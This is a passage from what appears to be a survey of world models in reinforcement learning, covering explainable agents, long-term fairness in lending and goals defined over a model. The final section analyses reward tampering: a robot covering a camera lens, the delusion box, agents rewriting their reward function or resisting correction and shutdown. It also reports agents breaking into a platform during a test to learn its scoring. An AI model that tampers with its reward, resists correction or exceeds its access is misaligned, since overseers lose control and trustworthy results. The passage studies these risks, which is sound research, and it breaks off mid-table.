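A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), added decision trees but still needed experts to supply the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns the graph from data. Its method links a present variable to a future one if the two remain statistically dependent given all the other present variables. Neural networks learn the equations and weights for how much each link matters under a given action. To explain an action, the method runs the most likely rollout, joins the links from step to step and highlights every path that reaches the reward.

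In a test environment full of misleading correlations, this method recovered the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy. A version that skipped causal discovery and relied on the weights alone reached 90%. Fewer links make a graph easier to read but give the model less information to predict with. In four control and strategy tasks, though, agents trained with the causal model earned almost as much reward as agents trained with dense models. The method still needs someone to supply the variables, so it can't start from camera images.

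One of Yu and colleagues' graphs, for a *StarCraft II* mini-game, shows no link between the number of workers and the amount of money, although any human player knows that more workers bring in more money. The agent had built too few workers during training for the link to show up in the data. The graph is wrong about the game but useful for explaining this agent, because the agent practised on rollouts from the same model and could not have learned the link from them.

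### What the agent learned to expect

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that value estimates alone do not generally reveal what an agent expects to happen. The proof uses a small environment in which two first actions lead along different paths to the same reward of 2. Both actions have a value of 2, so the value does not show which path the agent expects to follow. The hospital's corridor and lift are similar, since both have a value of 6.

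Their remedy is to record more during training. Alongside its value estimate $Q(s,a)$, the agent keeps a belief map $H(s,a)$, which counts how often it expects to visit each later state and take each action there. Whenever training updates the value, it updates the map in the same way:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(1_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^{*}) - H(s,a)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $1_{s,a}$ adds one visit to the current state and action, and $a^{*}$ is the action with the highest value in the next state $s'$. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the agent's value estimate. For the robot, the sums are

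$$\text{corridor: } 2 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0\ (\text{fallen}) = 6$$

$$\text{lift: } 2 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0\ (\text{returned}) = 6$$

The maps differ even though the totals are equal, so subtracting one map from the other gives a contrastive explanation. Yau and colleagues did this for a simulated taxi and found two different routes that the agent rated equally good.

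A belief map also shows the agent's mistaken beliefs. One blackjack agent was trained on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its map showed an exaggerated chance of going bust on the next card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. A simulation of the real game would not have revealed this reason, because it would have shown the true odds.

The exact match between map and value holds only for tables, because deep networks start from random weights, which breaks the proof. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrongly attributed intention could lead people to blame the wrong party after an accident. "Intention" also overstates what the map contains, since it includes every state the agent expects, wanted or not. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of a robot surgeon that intends to save a patient but whose operation causes the patient's death. A map of expected states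 would include the possible death even though the robot did not intend it.

### What would have had to be different

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) presents a method that generates an image of a situation in which the agent would have done what the user expected. Users who can't retrain the agent may still be able to change its surroundings, and the image shows them what to change. The method adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3. The user names the expected action, the ordinary world model predicts the state it would lead to, and the reverse model works backwards from there to a likely earlier state. A decoder turns this earlier state into the image.

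To train the reverse model, Singh and colleagues play the agent's recorded experience backwards, pair each image with the action that led to it, and remove the rewards. If the nurse had expected the hospital robot to take the lift, the method might produce a picture of the lift without its "out of order" sign.

The reverse model learns which states usually came before a given result. The procedure does not run the policy on the generated picture to confirm that the agent would choose the expected action there. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids this problem in environments with discrete states by searching for the smallest changes to the state that alter the policy's actual choice.

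In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) also run the policy. One of their methods goes back several steps and looks for other actions that would have led to a different decision now. They tested it on 100 decisions by an agent that moves bicycles between stations in a simulated sharing scheme. Their three search methods averaged between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, and every state they produced was possible. A generator trained in advance took less than a millisecond, but 18% of its states broke basic rules, for example by putting more bicycles in a station than it could hold.

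The searches need an environment that they can reset to an earlier moment. A hospital doesn't have one, so it would have to search inside the world model and accept the model's errors.

### The robot's reasons and the building's facts

The main objection to these explanations is that a world model fitted after training may describe the environment rather than the policy's reasons. Suppose the robot has no safety rule, and half of its corridor trips during training happened to end in a fall. It values the corridor at 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 and takes the long way, which is worth 5. Engineers later fit an accurate world model, which predicts a fall on one trip in five, and tell the nurse that the robot avoids the corridor because of this risk. That estimate is correct, but a robot that had learned it would value the corridor at 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 and take it.

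Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, face this objection directly because they explain model-free agents, which have no explicit model of their own to consult. Their method has four steps:

1. Record a trained agent's play and convert it into features that experts have chosen, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game.
2. For each pair of features, fit a statistical model of how a change in one affects the next change in the other while the remaining features stay fixed.
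3. Keep a link if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.
4. To explain a particular moment, recalculate the strength of each link for the situation at that moment.

In MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, one graph linked barracks to more ranged units, and more ranged units to fewer enemy heavy units. The agent then built a ranged unit, which destroyed an enemy heavy unit. The method assumes that the features include every common cause, so an unrecorded one, such as the puddle in the porter example, would mislead it.

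Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs are meant to match the agent's behaviour, not to recover its internal reasoning. They tested this by using the graphs to predict the agent's actions. In a small version of MicroRTS, the predictions were right 86% of the time, against 80% for a decision tree. In Cart Pole, the decision tree did better, with 94% against 91%.

A model's success in predicting an agent's behaviour is weak evidence that it captures the agent's reasons. In *StarCraft II*, Madumal and colleagues' equations predicted the agent's next action with up to 95% accuracy, although the agent never used them. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found in regression tasks that a simple model can closely reproduce a neural network's outputs and still miss what makes the network more accurate than simpler models. Explanations of risk may not even match the agent's own risk estimates.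 In *xSRL* (2024), the smallest normalised error between the two was 33% among agents with an added safety mechanism. da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that explanations from a structural causal model were 82% more stable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

Errors in a world model undermine its explanations much less when the agent also uses that model to plan. If a safety shield stops the agent from entering a corridor because it falls in 102 of 512 simulated rollouts, the log of those rollouts records the calculation that produced the decision. The explanation remains accurate even if the model is wrong, because the decision was based on the same error.

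Dreamer's policy and the policy that Yu and colleagues trained in their causal model are intermediate cases. Each policy learned from its model's rollouts but doesn't consult them when it acts. It may have picked up a shortcut, such as avoiding any corridor with a yellow sign. In that case, rollouts made afterwards would still show the fall, even though the policy was reacting to the sign.

Even a planner's log is incomplete, because beyond the end of each rollout the planner relies on a value function, which returns a number without describing the events behind it. The classifiers that translate latent states into words can also make mistakes. *Interpretable by Design* (2025) proposes building agents whose learned model people can query directly, since after-the-fact methods have to extract information from networks that weren't designed to provide it. That would give the nurse better access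 to the model's predictions, but she would still need to know whether the policy had used them.

### Testing an explanation against the policy

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the decision, and an engineer can test this by changing the supposed reason. If the robot avoids the corridor because its model predicts too many falls, lowering only the predicted risk to below 5% should send it down the corridor. If it still takes the long way, the explanation is false. For a policy that doesn't consult a model, the engineer can edit the observation, for example by removing the wet patch from the image. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test by altering a Sokoban agent's plan inside its network, and the agent's route changed.

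The explanation could pass one test and still be wrong. Removing the wet patch might also remove the reflection that the policy was responding to. The edited image may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the policy's reaction reveals little about its ordinary behaviour.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test for explanations written by a language model. The system splits a draft explanation into separate claims, edits the state in ways that should change the agent's action if a claim is true, and runs the real policy. For example, if one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, the system can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. It deletes or rewrites claims that fail.

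They evaluated it on 41 questions about three agents in Crafter, the simplified *Minecraft*. One agent sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. For each explanation, a second language model derived five predictions about what the agent would do in edited states, which were marked right or wrong according to what the real policy did. Explanations from an unaided language model scored 0.14, and the best existing system scored 0.20. Adding the checks raised the score to 0.46, while asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running the policy gave 0.18. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but a score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true.

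### What people gain from the explanations

The papers by Yau, Yu, Gajcin and their respective colleagues report no user studies of their own, although Gajcin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which counterfactual explanations improved people's understanding of an agent. Five other papers do report user studies. In one of them, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested whether contrast itself makes explanations more helpful.

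| Study | Participants | Task | Main result | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | 82 | choose the more helpful of two explanations | preferred more information, and explanations of whole policies | not measured |
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 | predict the agent's next action | 10.9 points out of 16 with causal explanations, 8.5 with none | no significant difference |
| Narayanan and colleagues | 87, of whom 36 excluded | predict the agent's action in a maze | contrastive explanations never significantly better | not measured |
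| Singh and colleagues | 70 | identify why the agent failed | 65% correct with generated images, 27% without | higher with the images |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 experts | predict the next few steps of a game | 8 of 8 correct with causal graphs, 4 of 8 without | rated above 4 out of 5, with no comparison |

Madumal and colleagues' result is the best evidence that causal chains help people predict an agent's actions. Their scoring gave one point for "I don't know", so a participant who always gave that answer would have scored 8. People who saw only the video scored barely more. The simpler causal explanations beat both the video alone and explanations that listed the relevant variables (9.0 points). A more detailed causal version scored 10.2, not significantly better than no explanation. Participants rated the simpler causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the lists of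 variables, but did not report understanding significantly more.

Narayanan and colleagues compared complete and contrastive decision trees as descriptions of an agent's policy. The contrastive trees replaced some actions with "same as Alice", referring to a simple policy that participants had memorised. People answered faster with complete trees when both trees were large or when the complete one was smaller. Response times did not differ significantly when the contrastive tree was smaller, and accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. The trees described what the agent does, not what it expects to follow, so the result doesn't count directly against comparing rollouts. It does undermine the assumption that contrast helps because people use it in conversation. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the alternative in mind may take extra effort, though the nurse already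 had the corridor in mind when she asked.

In Singh and colleagues' study, an agent tried to make coffee in a fictional kitchen where someone had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants picked the cause of the failure from 16 combinations of an object and a change to it. The generated images raised the share of correct answers in all four scenarios, from 3% to 27% in the hardest and from 33% to 86% in the easiest. But each agent had trained in one fixed layout, so the images tended to show the kitchen before the change, and participants could find the cause by comparing pictures. The study is good evidence that the images help people diagnose a failure, but it didn't test whether they help people predict what the agent would do in other settings.

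Zhang and colleagues treat their expert study as exploratory because eight people are too few for a statistical comparison. One expert needed help understanding that two units with negative effects on each other represented a trade-off, not a contradiction.

### Trust without accuracy

A plausible explanation might make people trust an agent more than they should. Singh and colleagues' participants reported more trust when they saw the generated images, although the researchers had deliberately overfitted the agents and participants watched four failures. That added trust seems unwarranted if it was trust in the agents, but some questions, such as whether the participant was "wary of the tool", may have measured trust in the error reports, which had been helpful. By contrast, Madumal and colleagues found that people predicted the agent better without trusting it significantly more. They suggest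 that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

Kim and colleagues' results show that a fluent explanation may not be faithful. The unaided language model's explanations scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness, while the checked explanations scored 0.97 and 0.46. A reader who judged by fluency would have slightly preferred the less faithful ones. Language models also assigned the fluency scores, so this is not direct evidence about human trust. None of the five user studies gave people both an accurate and an inaccurate explanation of the same decision, so they can't show whether people's trust follows accuracy.

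## How can a model of consequences be used to judge fairness?

A system's decisions may change people's circumstances, so an explanation of one decision can't show whether the system is fair over time. When a bank grants a loan, it affects the borrower's credit score, which affects their next application. To judge the bank's policy, an auditor needs a world model in which the state is everyone's credit score, the actions are the bank's decisions, and the predictions are the scores that follow.

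The usual fairness measures cover a single round of decisions. Demographic parity requires a bank to approve loans for the same share of applicants in each group. Equality of opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay.

### How equal approvals can lower a group's scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what these rules do to credit scores. In their experiments, repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. A borrower who repays with probability $p$ can therefore expect a change of

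$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150$$

The average change in a borrower's score is positive only if the probability of repayment, $p$, is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan expects a profit only if $p$ is above 0.8. The bank's own interest therefore leads it to avoid loans that would lower scores on average.

Suppose group A has 100 people and group B has 500. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default.

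| Chance of repaying | People in A | People in B | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 350 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 150 | −2 | −60 |

The next table shows the most profitable policy under each rule, and a fourth policy that does as much as possible for A's scores.

| Policy | Loans to A | Loans to B | Bank's profit | Average change in A | Average change in B |
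|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20 | 350 | 185 | +10.5 | +36.8 |
| Demographic parity | 70 | 350 | 115 | −6 | +36.8 |
| Equality of opportunity | 40 | 238 | 119 | +12 | +25 |
| Best for A's scores | 40 | 350 | 175 | +12 | +36.8 |

Under demographic parity, the bank keeps all its profitable loans to B and approves the same share of A, 70%. That includes 30 people in A who will probably default, and their losses outweigh the gains of the other 40. Equality of opportunity works better for A here, but the bank complies partly by turning away about a third of B's reliable borrowers. The fourth policy illustrates Liu and colleagues' alternative, which maximises the improvement in A's scores within a limit on the bank's lost profit.

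Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equality of opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost ten times as much, neither rule lowered the average. They also prove that either rule can raise or lower a group's scores, so neither is better in general. Both rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, because an unconstrained bank then lends that group too little.

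### What happens over many rounds

D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many rounds in 2020. Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that a bank that followed equality of opportunity lent too much to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under a profit-maximising bank. But the group received significantly more loans. Whether the group was better off depends on whether one measures its welfare by credit scores or access to credit.

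The simulations also showed that a bank can satisfy equality of opportunity in every round and violate it overall. Suppose that in the first round the bank approves 90% of the applicants in each group who would repay, and in the second round it approves 50%. If group A has 10 such applicants in the first round and 90 in the second, while group B has 90 and then 10, the bank approves 54 of the 100 in group A and 86 of the 100 in group B.

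People may also stop applying to a bank that keeps refusing them. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator that includes this response. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with characteristics from a public dataset on incomes, and the men start out wealthier. A repaid loan makes the borrower wealthier. Members of a group apply more often when the group is wealthier or has recently received more approvals.

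The researchers trained each lender for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps, ran it for another 3,000 episodes, and averaged the results over ten runs. The lenders in the table used a learning algorithm that accounts for how a policy changes who applies.

| Lender's goal besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
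| Reduce the gap in approvals of creditworthy people | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Reduce the gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Raise the poorer group's wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Raise the two groups' combined wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 |

The second lender soon equalised approval rates. Training raises the weight on its fairness goal only while the approval gap persists, so the weight then fell to its minimum and the lender went back to maximising profit. Men ended up filing four times as many applications as women and receiving four times as many loans per person. The third lender's goal was harder to satisfy because the wealth gap kept reopening. This lender nearly eliminated the wealth gap and kept about two thirds of the maximum profit.

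Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires equal outcomes rather than equal decisions. Their results support this only for lenders that penalised the wealth gap itself. The last two lenders in the table also had goals about wealth, but they overshot, and women's wealth grew seven to ten times as fast as men's. The corresponding lenders with goals about approvals ended with average gaps of 208 and 535, although these varied enormously between runs. Group averages also hide differences within each group. When the goal concerned approvals, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, whereas the lender that reduced the wealth gap lent to almost everyone.

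The simulator is also biased towards generous lending, because a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. It therefore can't reproduce the harm in Liu and colleagues' model, where excessive lending lowers a group's scores.

An outcome that is fair on average may not last. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) studies a simple model in which two groups with equal advantages reach parity in the long run, but chance repeatedly drives them apart for a while. If one group has a very small advantage from its social network, the separation can become permanent. This is a reason to keep checking a policy after the groups first reach parity.

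### Is the gap due to the policy or the environment?

An auditor who finds a growing gap will want to know whether the bank is causing it. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) represents the whole process as a structural causal model. One equation produces the credit scores, another the bank's decisions and a third the repayments. To test a new policy, the auditor replaces the equation for decisions and leaves the others unchanged.

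The repayment equation is the hardest to learn, because the bank's records show repayment only for approved loans. Creager and colleagues compared two ways of estimating a new policy's results from such records. One predicted the result of each loan from the borrower's score and group. The other corrected those predictions by giving extra weight to loans that the old policy had been unlikely to make. The corrected estimates were more accurate for both groups and led to a better policy. But the correction requires some randomness in the bank's past decisions, because if the bank has never lent to people with low scores, there are no loans to them to reweight.

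Creager and colleagues also tested how errors in the model build up over several rounds. When they gave both groups the same repayment curve instead of the correct one for each, the bank's predicted profit barely changed, but each group's predicted scores changed much more. A bank whose model predicts profits accurately could therefore still be wrong about how its loans affect borrowers.

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, divide inequality into three sources: differences inherited from the past, differences in the agent's decisions, and unfair dynamics. The dynamics are fair if group membership has no direct effect on the reward or the next state. To test this, the auditor trains a world model that takes the group $z$ as an extra input and calculates the direct effect on the next state:

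$$\sum_{s,a}\left(\mathbb{E}[S' \mid z_1, s, a] - \mathbb{E}[S' \mid z_0, s, a]\right)P(s,a \mid z_0)$$

Here $z_0$ is the disadvantaged group. The formula compares people from both groups who are in the same state and receive the same decision, then averages over the states and decisions of the disadvantaged group. Suppose group A is disadvantaged, and a loan raises scores by 15 points more in group B than in group A for people with the same starting score, perhaps because employers pay B more. Suppose also that a refusal affects both groups equally. If the bank approves 60% of A, the direct effect is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points, which is how far apart the two groups would be after one round if they had started with the same scores and received the same decisions.

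If the dynamics are unfair, equal long-term outcomes require the bank to treat the groups differently. Deng and colleagues built a planner, InsightFair, that decides automatically when to do this. It measures the direct effects in its world model and allows different treatment if they are not zero. Otherwise, it treats the groups alike once their states are nearly equal. It also constrains the predicted gap in total reward between the groups. In a simulation where an agent sent resources to deal with incidents such as rat infestations, InsightFair considerably reduced that gap and earned slightly less reward than an ordinary planner. An alternative that forced the two groups into similar states also narrowed the gap, but partly by making the advantaged group worse off.

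The formula assigns responsibility correctly only if the state includes everything relevant. If the bank's records omit income and people in A earn less, an inherited difference in income will look like unfair dynamics. Liu and colleagues also note that separate thresholds for each group may be challenged in court. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes earlier work in which a ban on using group membership hindered long-term fairness. But the paper itself finds that a short-term requirement based on who benefits from decisions need not conflict with the long-term goal.

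### Reward, constraint or audit

A designer can use predictions about fairness in three ways. The simplest is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the designer has to revise the penalty's weight when profits change, as with the hospital's penalty for falls. Penalising the wrong quantity can also do harm. Liu and colleagues show that as the penalty for unequal approvals rises, the bank moves gradually from its most profitable policy to full demographic parity. In the example with 100 people in A, a heavy enough penalty would lower A's scores.

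The designer could constrain predicted outcomes by requiring that A's average score not fall, which would rule out the second policy in the table. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a classification algorithm for constraints of this kind, and proves that its chance of returning an unfair solution is below a tolerance the user sets. The designer must also decide when the constraint applies. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), policies optimised for long-term fairness eventually brought the two groups' loan and repayment rates close together, but the rates differed widely during the first 20 steps.

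An audit runs a policy forward in a model without changing it. The auditor can measure outcomes that the policy never trained on, such as how many people never receive a loan. *FairSense* (2025) applies this approach to lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing, and measures how much long-term fairness depends on each design choice and each assumption about the environment. It takes its assumptions from published studies and acknowledges that its results are only as valid as the environment model.

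An audit is worth doing even when the reward or a constraint already includes fairness, because these cover only what the designer thought to measure. But the auditor should build a separate model, because the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the model it was trained on, and an audit using that same model would miss this.

### Counterfactual fairness

Causal models also make it possible to ask whether a decision was fair to one person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let $Z$ be the group, $X$ the person's other recorded features, $U$ the unrecorded background factors and $\hat{Y}$ the decision. The definition requires that for every possible decision $y$ and every alternative group $z'$,

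$$P(\hat{Y}_{Z \leftarrow z}(U) = y \mid X = x, Z = z) = P(\hat{Y}_{Z \leftarrow z'}(U) = y \mid X = x, Z = z)$$

The right side follows the same steps as the counterfactual about the robot's wheels, with the person's group changed instead of the wheels.

Suppose that in a causal model, everyone's score is 600 plus a personal background term, and members of group B get another 50 points, 30 from living in better-served postcodes and 20 from higher incomes. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 660. An applicant from group A scores 620, so their background term is 20. Had the same applicant been in group B, they would have scored 670 and received the loan. The bank's rule is therefore unfair to this applicant, even though it never uses group membership. A rule based only on the background term would be counterfactually fair.

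Path-specific fairness counts only the causal routes that someone has judged unfair. If $M$ stands for the variables on the permitted routes, the right side of the definition becomes

$$P(\hat{Y}_{Z \leftarrow z',\, M \leftarrow M_z}(U) = y \mid X = x, Z = z)$$

where $M_z$ is the value that $M$ takes under the person's actual group. If income is a permitted route and postcode is not, the applicant's income stays the same and the score rises by only 30 points, to 650. The bank would still refuse the loan, so its decision is fair by this definition.

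Counterfactual fairness needs structural equations for every feature that depends on group membership and affects the decision. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that variants of the definition also need complete demographic records, which many organisations lack. The path-specific version also needs equations that separate the routes by which group membership affects the decision, and a judgement about which routes are acceptable. An ordinary world model provides none of this because it has only transition probabilities.

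Counterfactual fairness doesn't protect against delayed harm, since it concerns the decision and not its consequences. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes a related criticism in its title. If the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, averaging the definition over all applicants gives equal approval rates, which is the rule that lowered A's scores in the lending example.

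### Objections to causal fairness

Some critics doubt that it makes sense to change a person's race or sex in a model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) argues that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. An applicant of another race might have grown up in the same street, or in a street typical of that race, and the two versions could have very different credit scores. Creager and colleagues acknowledge a deeper version of the criticism, that society ascribes race to people, so a model that treats race as a cause of their position may misrepresent what race is.

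Deng and colleagues reply that researchers can estimate the effects of group membership under suitable structural assumptions, even though nobody can change it in practice. This addresses the practical difficulty but doesn't settle what the counterfactual means. Liu and colleagues avoid the question because their model requires only the effect of a loan on a borrower's score. The bank can intervene on loans, and they use group membership only to sort the results. This seems the safer approach for judging a policy's consequences, although it can't show whether an individual applicant would have received a different decision if they had belonged to another group.

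Another objection is that the data can't confirm the causal graph and may even contradict its assumptions. Fawkes and colleagues argued in 2022 that the causal models common in fairness research treat group membership almost as if it were assigned at random, and that this assumption can fail because datasets contain only selected people. Suppose only people with scores of at least 600 apply for loans. Applicants from A then need a background term of at least 0, but applicants from B need only −50. Even if the background term has the same distribution in both groups across the whole population, its distribution differs between the two groups of applicants. A designer can add the decision to apply to the model, as Palit and colleagues do, but learning how people make that decision requires information about those who never applied.

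Biased records can also cause errors in a model that contains no claims about race. If the bank has never lent to the people in A who would repay 40% of the time, its model has to estimate their repayment rate without data on them. If the estimate were 70%, the model would predict that demographic parity raises A's average score by about 14 points, when it would actually lower it by 6. The bank could collect the missing data by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, but many of them would default and lose 150 points each. The same problem arises in predictive policing. As Liu and colleagues note, police watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely and therefore record more crime there. A world model trained on those records would not separate crime from police attention.

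Causal definitions can also lead to policies that are worse than an available alternative. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all environments, several of these definitions lead to a policy that everyone with preferences from a broad class would reject in favour of another. In their example of college admissions, the class includes everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity, however they weigh the two. The lending example shows how this can happen. If counterfactual fairness forces the bank to equalise approval rates, its most profitable option is the second policy in the table, but the fourth policy is better for the bank and for A, and no worse for B.

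However, the fourth policy approves 70% of B and only 40% of A. Someone who considers unequal approval wrong in itself would not agree that the policy is better for everyone, and no prediction about credit scores could settle that disagreement. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) makes the moral choice explicit. It uses social and legal norms to decide which differences between groups are unjust, then removes those differences from the data. In the example of the applicant with 620 points, a causal model can estimate that income accounts for 20 points of the 50-point gap between the groups. Whether the bank should disregard those 20 points depends on whether the difference in income is unjust.

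## How does defining goals over the model change what an agent tries to do?

Once people have decided what outcome they want, an agent's designers still have to choose what to calculate its score from. Suppose the hospital robot earns 10 for a delivery whenever a camera at the ward door registers a package, and loses 1 for every step. The robot could also spend one step taping a photograph of a package over the lens, and every later trial would score 10.

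| Plan | Steps | Chance the camera registers a package | Chance a package arrives | Return from predicted signal | Return from predicted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Long way | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Cover the lens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | −1 |

Both returns can come from the same world model, which correctly predicts that the photograph will fool the camera and that no package will arrive. A robot that maximises the predicted signal covers the lens, while one that uses its current goal to evaluate the predicted state of the ward scores that plan at −1 (0 for delivery, minus 1 for the step) and takes the lift instead.

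Adding a world model to an agent doesn't by itself stop it from manipulating its reward signal. Dreamer's reward predictor learns to predict the signal the agent receives, so a Dreamer agent that had once raised its reward by covering a camera lens could learn to do it again.

Covering the lens is reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by changing the process that computes it. In a related case, METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's platform during a test, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

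### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem a general form. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world outside. They asked which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box:

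- A reinforcement-learning agent uses it to set its reward to the maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by its observations, uses it to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores when it predicts its next observation correctly, so it makes the box output something predictable.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It does not use the box consistently, because the box's output tells it nothing about the world outside.

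The reinforcement-learning agent has to be fairly sure that the box exists before using it. If its average reward without the box is $\bar{r}$, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above $1/(2-\bar{r})$, if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.8, this threshold is 83%. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results but don't fully prove them.

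Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions is risky because the agent could earn the reward by making its observations easier to predict. For example, a robot could cover its camera lens, which would give it the easiest possible view to predict. Dreamer trains its world model to predict, but it does not choose actions to make prediction easier.

Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can change the agent's program. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it already receives the maximum reward and can lose reward only if something alters its program. Similarly, once the hospital robot has covered the lens, the main threat to its score is a person who takes the photograph down or switches the robot off.

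### Calculating utility from the model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate its utility from the model's hidden states. If $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $q$ the learned model and $z$ a possible sequence of hidden states, the utility is

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

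The history has to include the agent's own actions. If the robot has just taped a photograph over the lens, its model assigns a very low probability to a package having arrived, whatever the camera shows, so the utility is close to 0.

One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would also try to keep its observations accurate. A hidden switch keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. It can predict the switch on three of every four steps and must guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its own reading of the switch, but if it did so permanently, it would have to guess at every step and would average 0.5. An agent scored on matching the reading instead of the switch could overwrite the reading and average 1.

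This motive to keep observing disappears if the environment is deterministic and the agent's model is accurate. Hibbard notes that such an agent would place no extra value on continued observation, because it can predict everything without looking. It would neither gain nor lose anything by covering the lens.

The agent also depends on its model being right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair. A robot that evaluates predicted deliveries can likewise choose a plan that scores well only because its model is wrong (model exploitation).

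Hibbard demonstrates the approach in two small examples but does not prove it for agents in general. He does prove that an agent of this type will not rewrite its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and the environment cannot read or write its program. The agent judges every proposed rewrite by its current utility function, and a different function would lead to choices that score no better on it. This helps if the designers specified the right goal, but it is a problem if they want to correct a mistake.

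### Letting people correct the goal

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that converts information into reward, from tampering with its inputs. The robot tampers with the function by editing the file that sets the payment for each package, and with the inputs by covering the lens.

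Current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, addresses edits to the file. The agent evaluates simulated futures with the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function's settings at time $t$, an agent planning at time $k$ maximises

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

If the robot considers raising the payment to 1,000 per package, it still values the packages in that future at 10 each, so it gains nothing from the edit.

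Everitt and colleagues illustrate the effect on corrections with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. A user corrects the reward function if the agent crosses the user's tile. The agent can also change the rewards itself by standing on two other tiles. The table shows what an optimal agent of each type does.

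| How the agent evaluates plans | What it does | What it may still have an incentive to do |
|---|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | pays itself for both objects and collects both | change the reward function |
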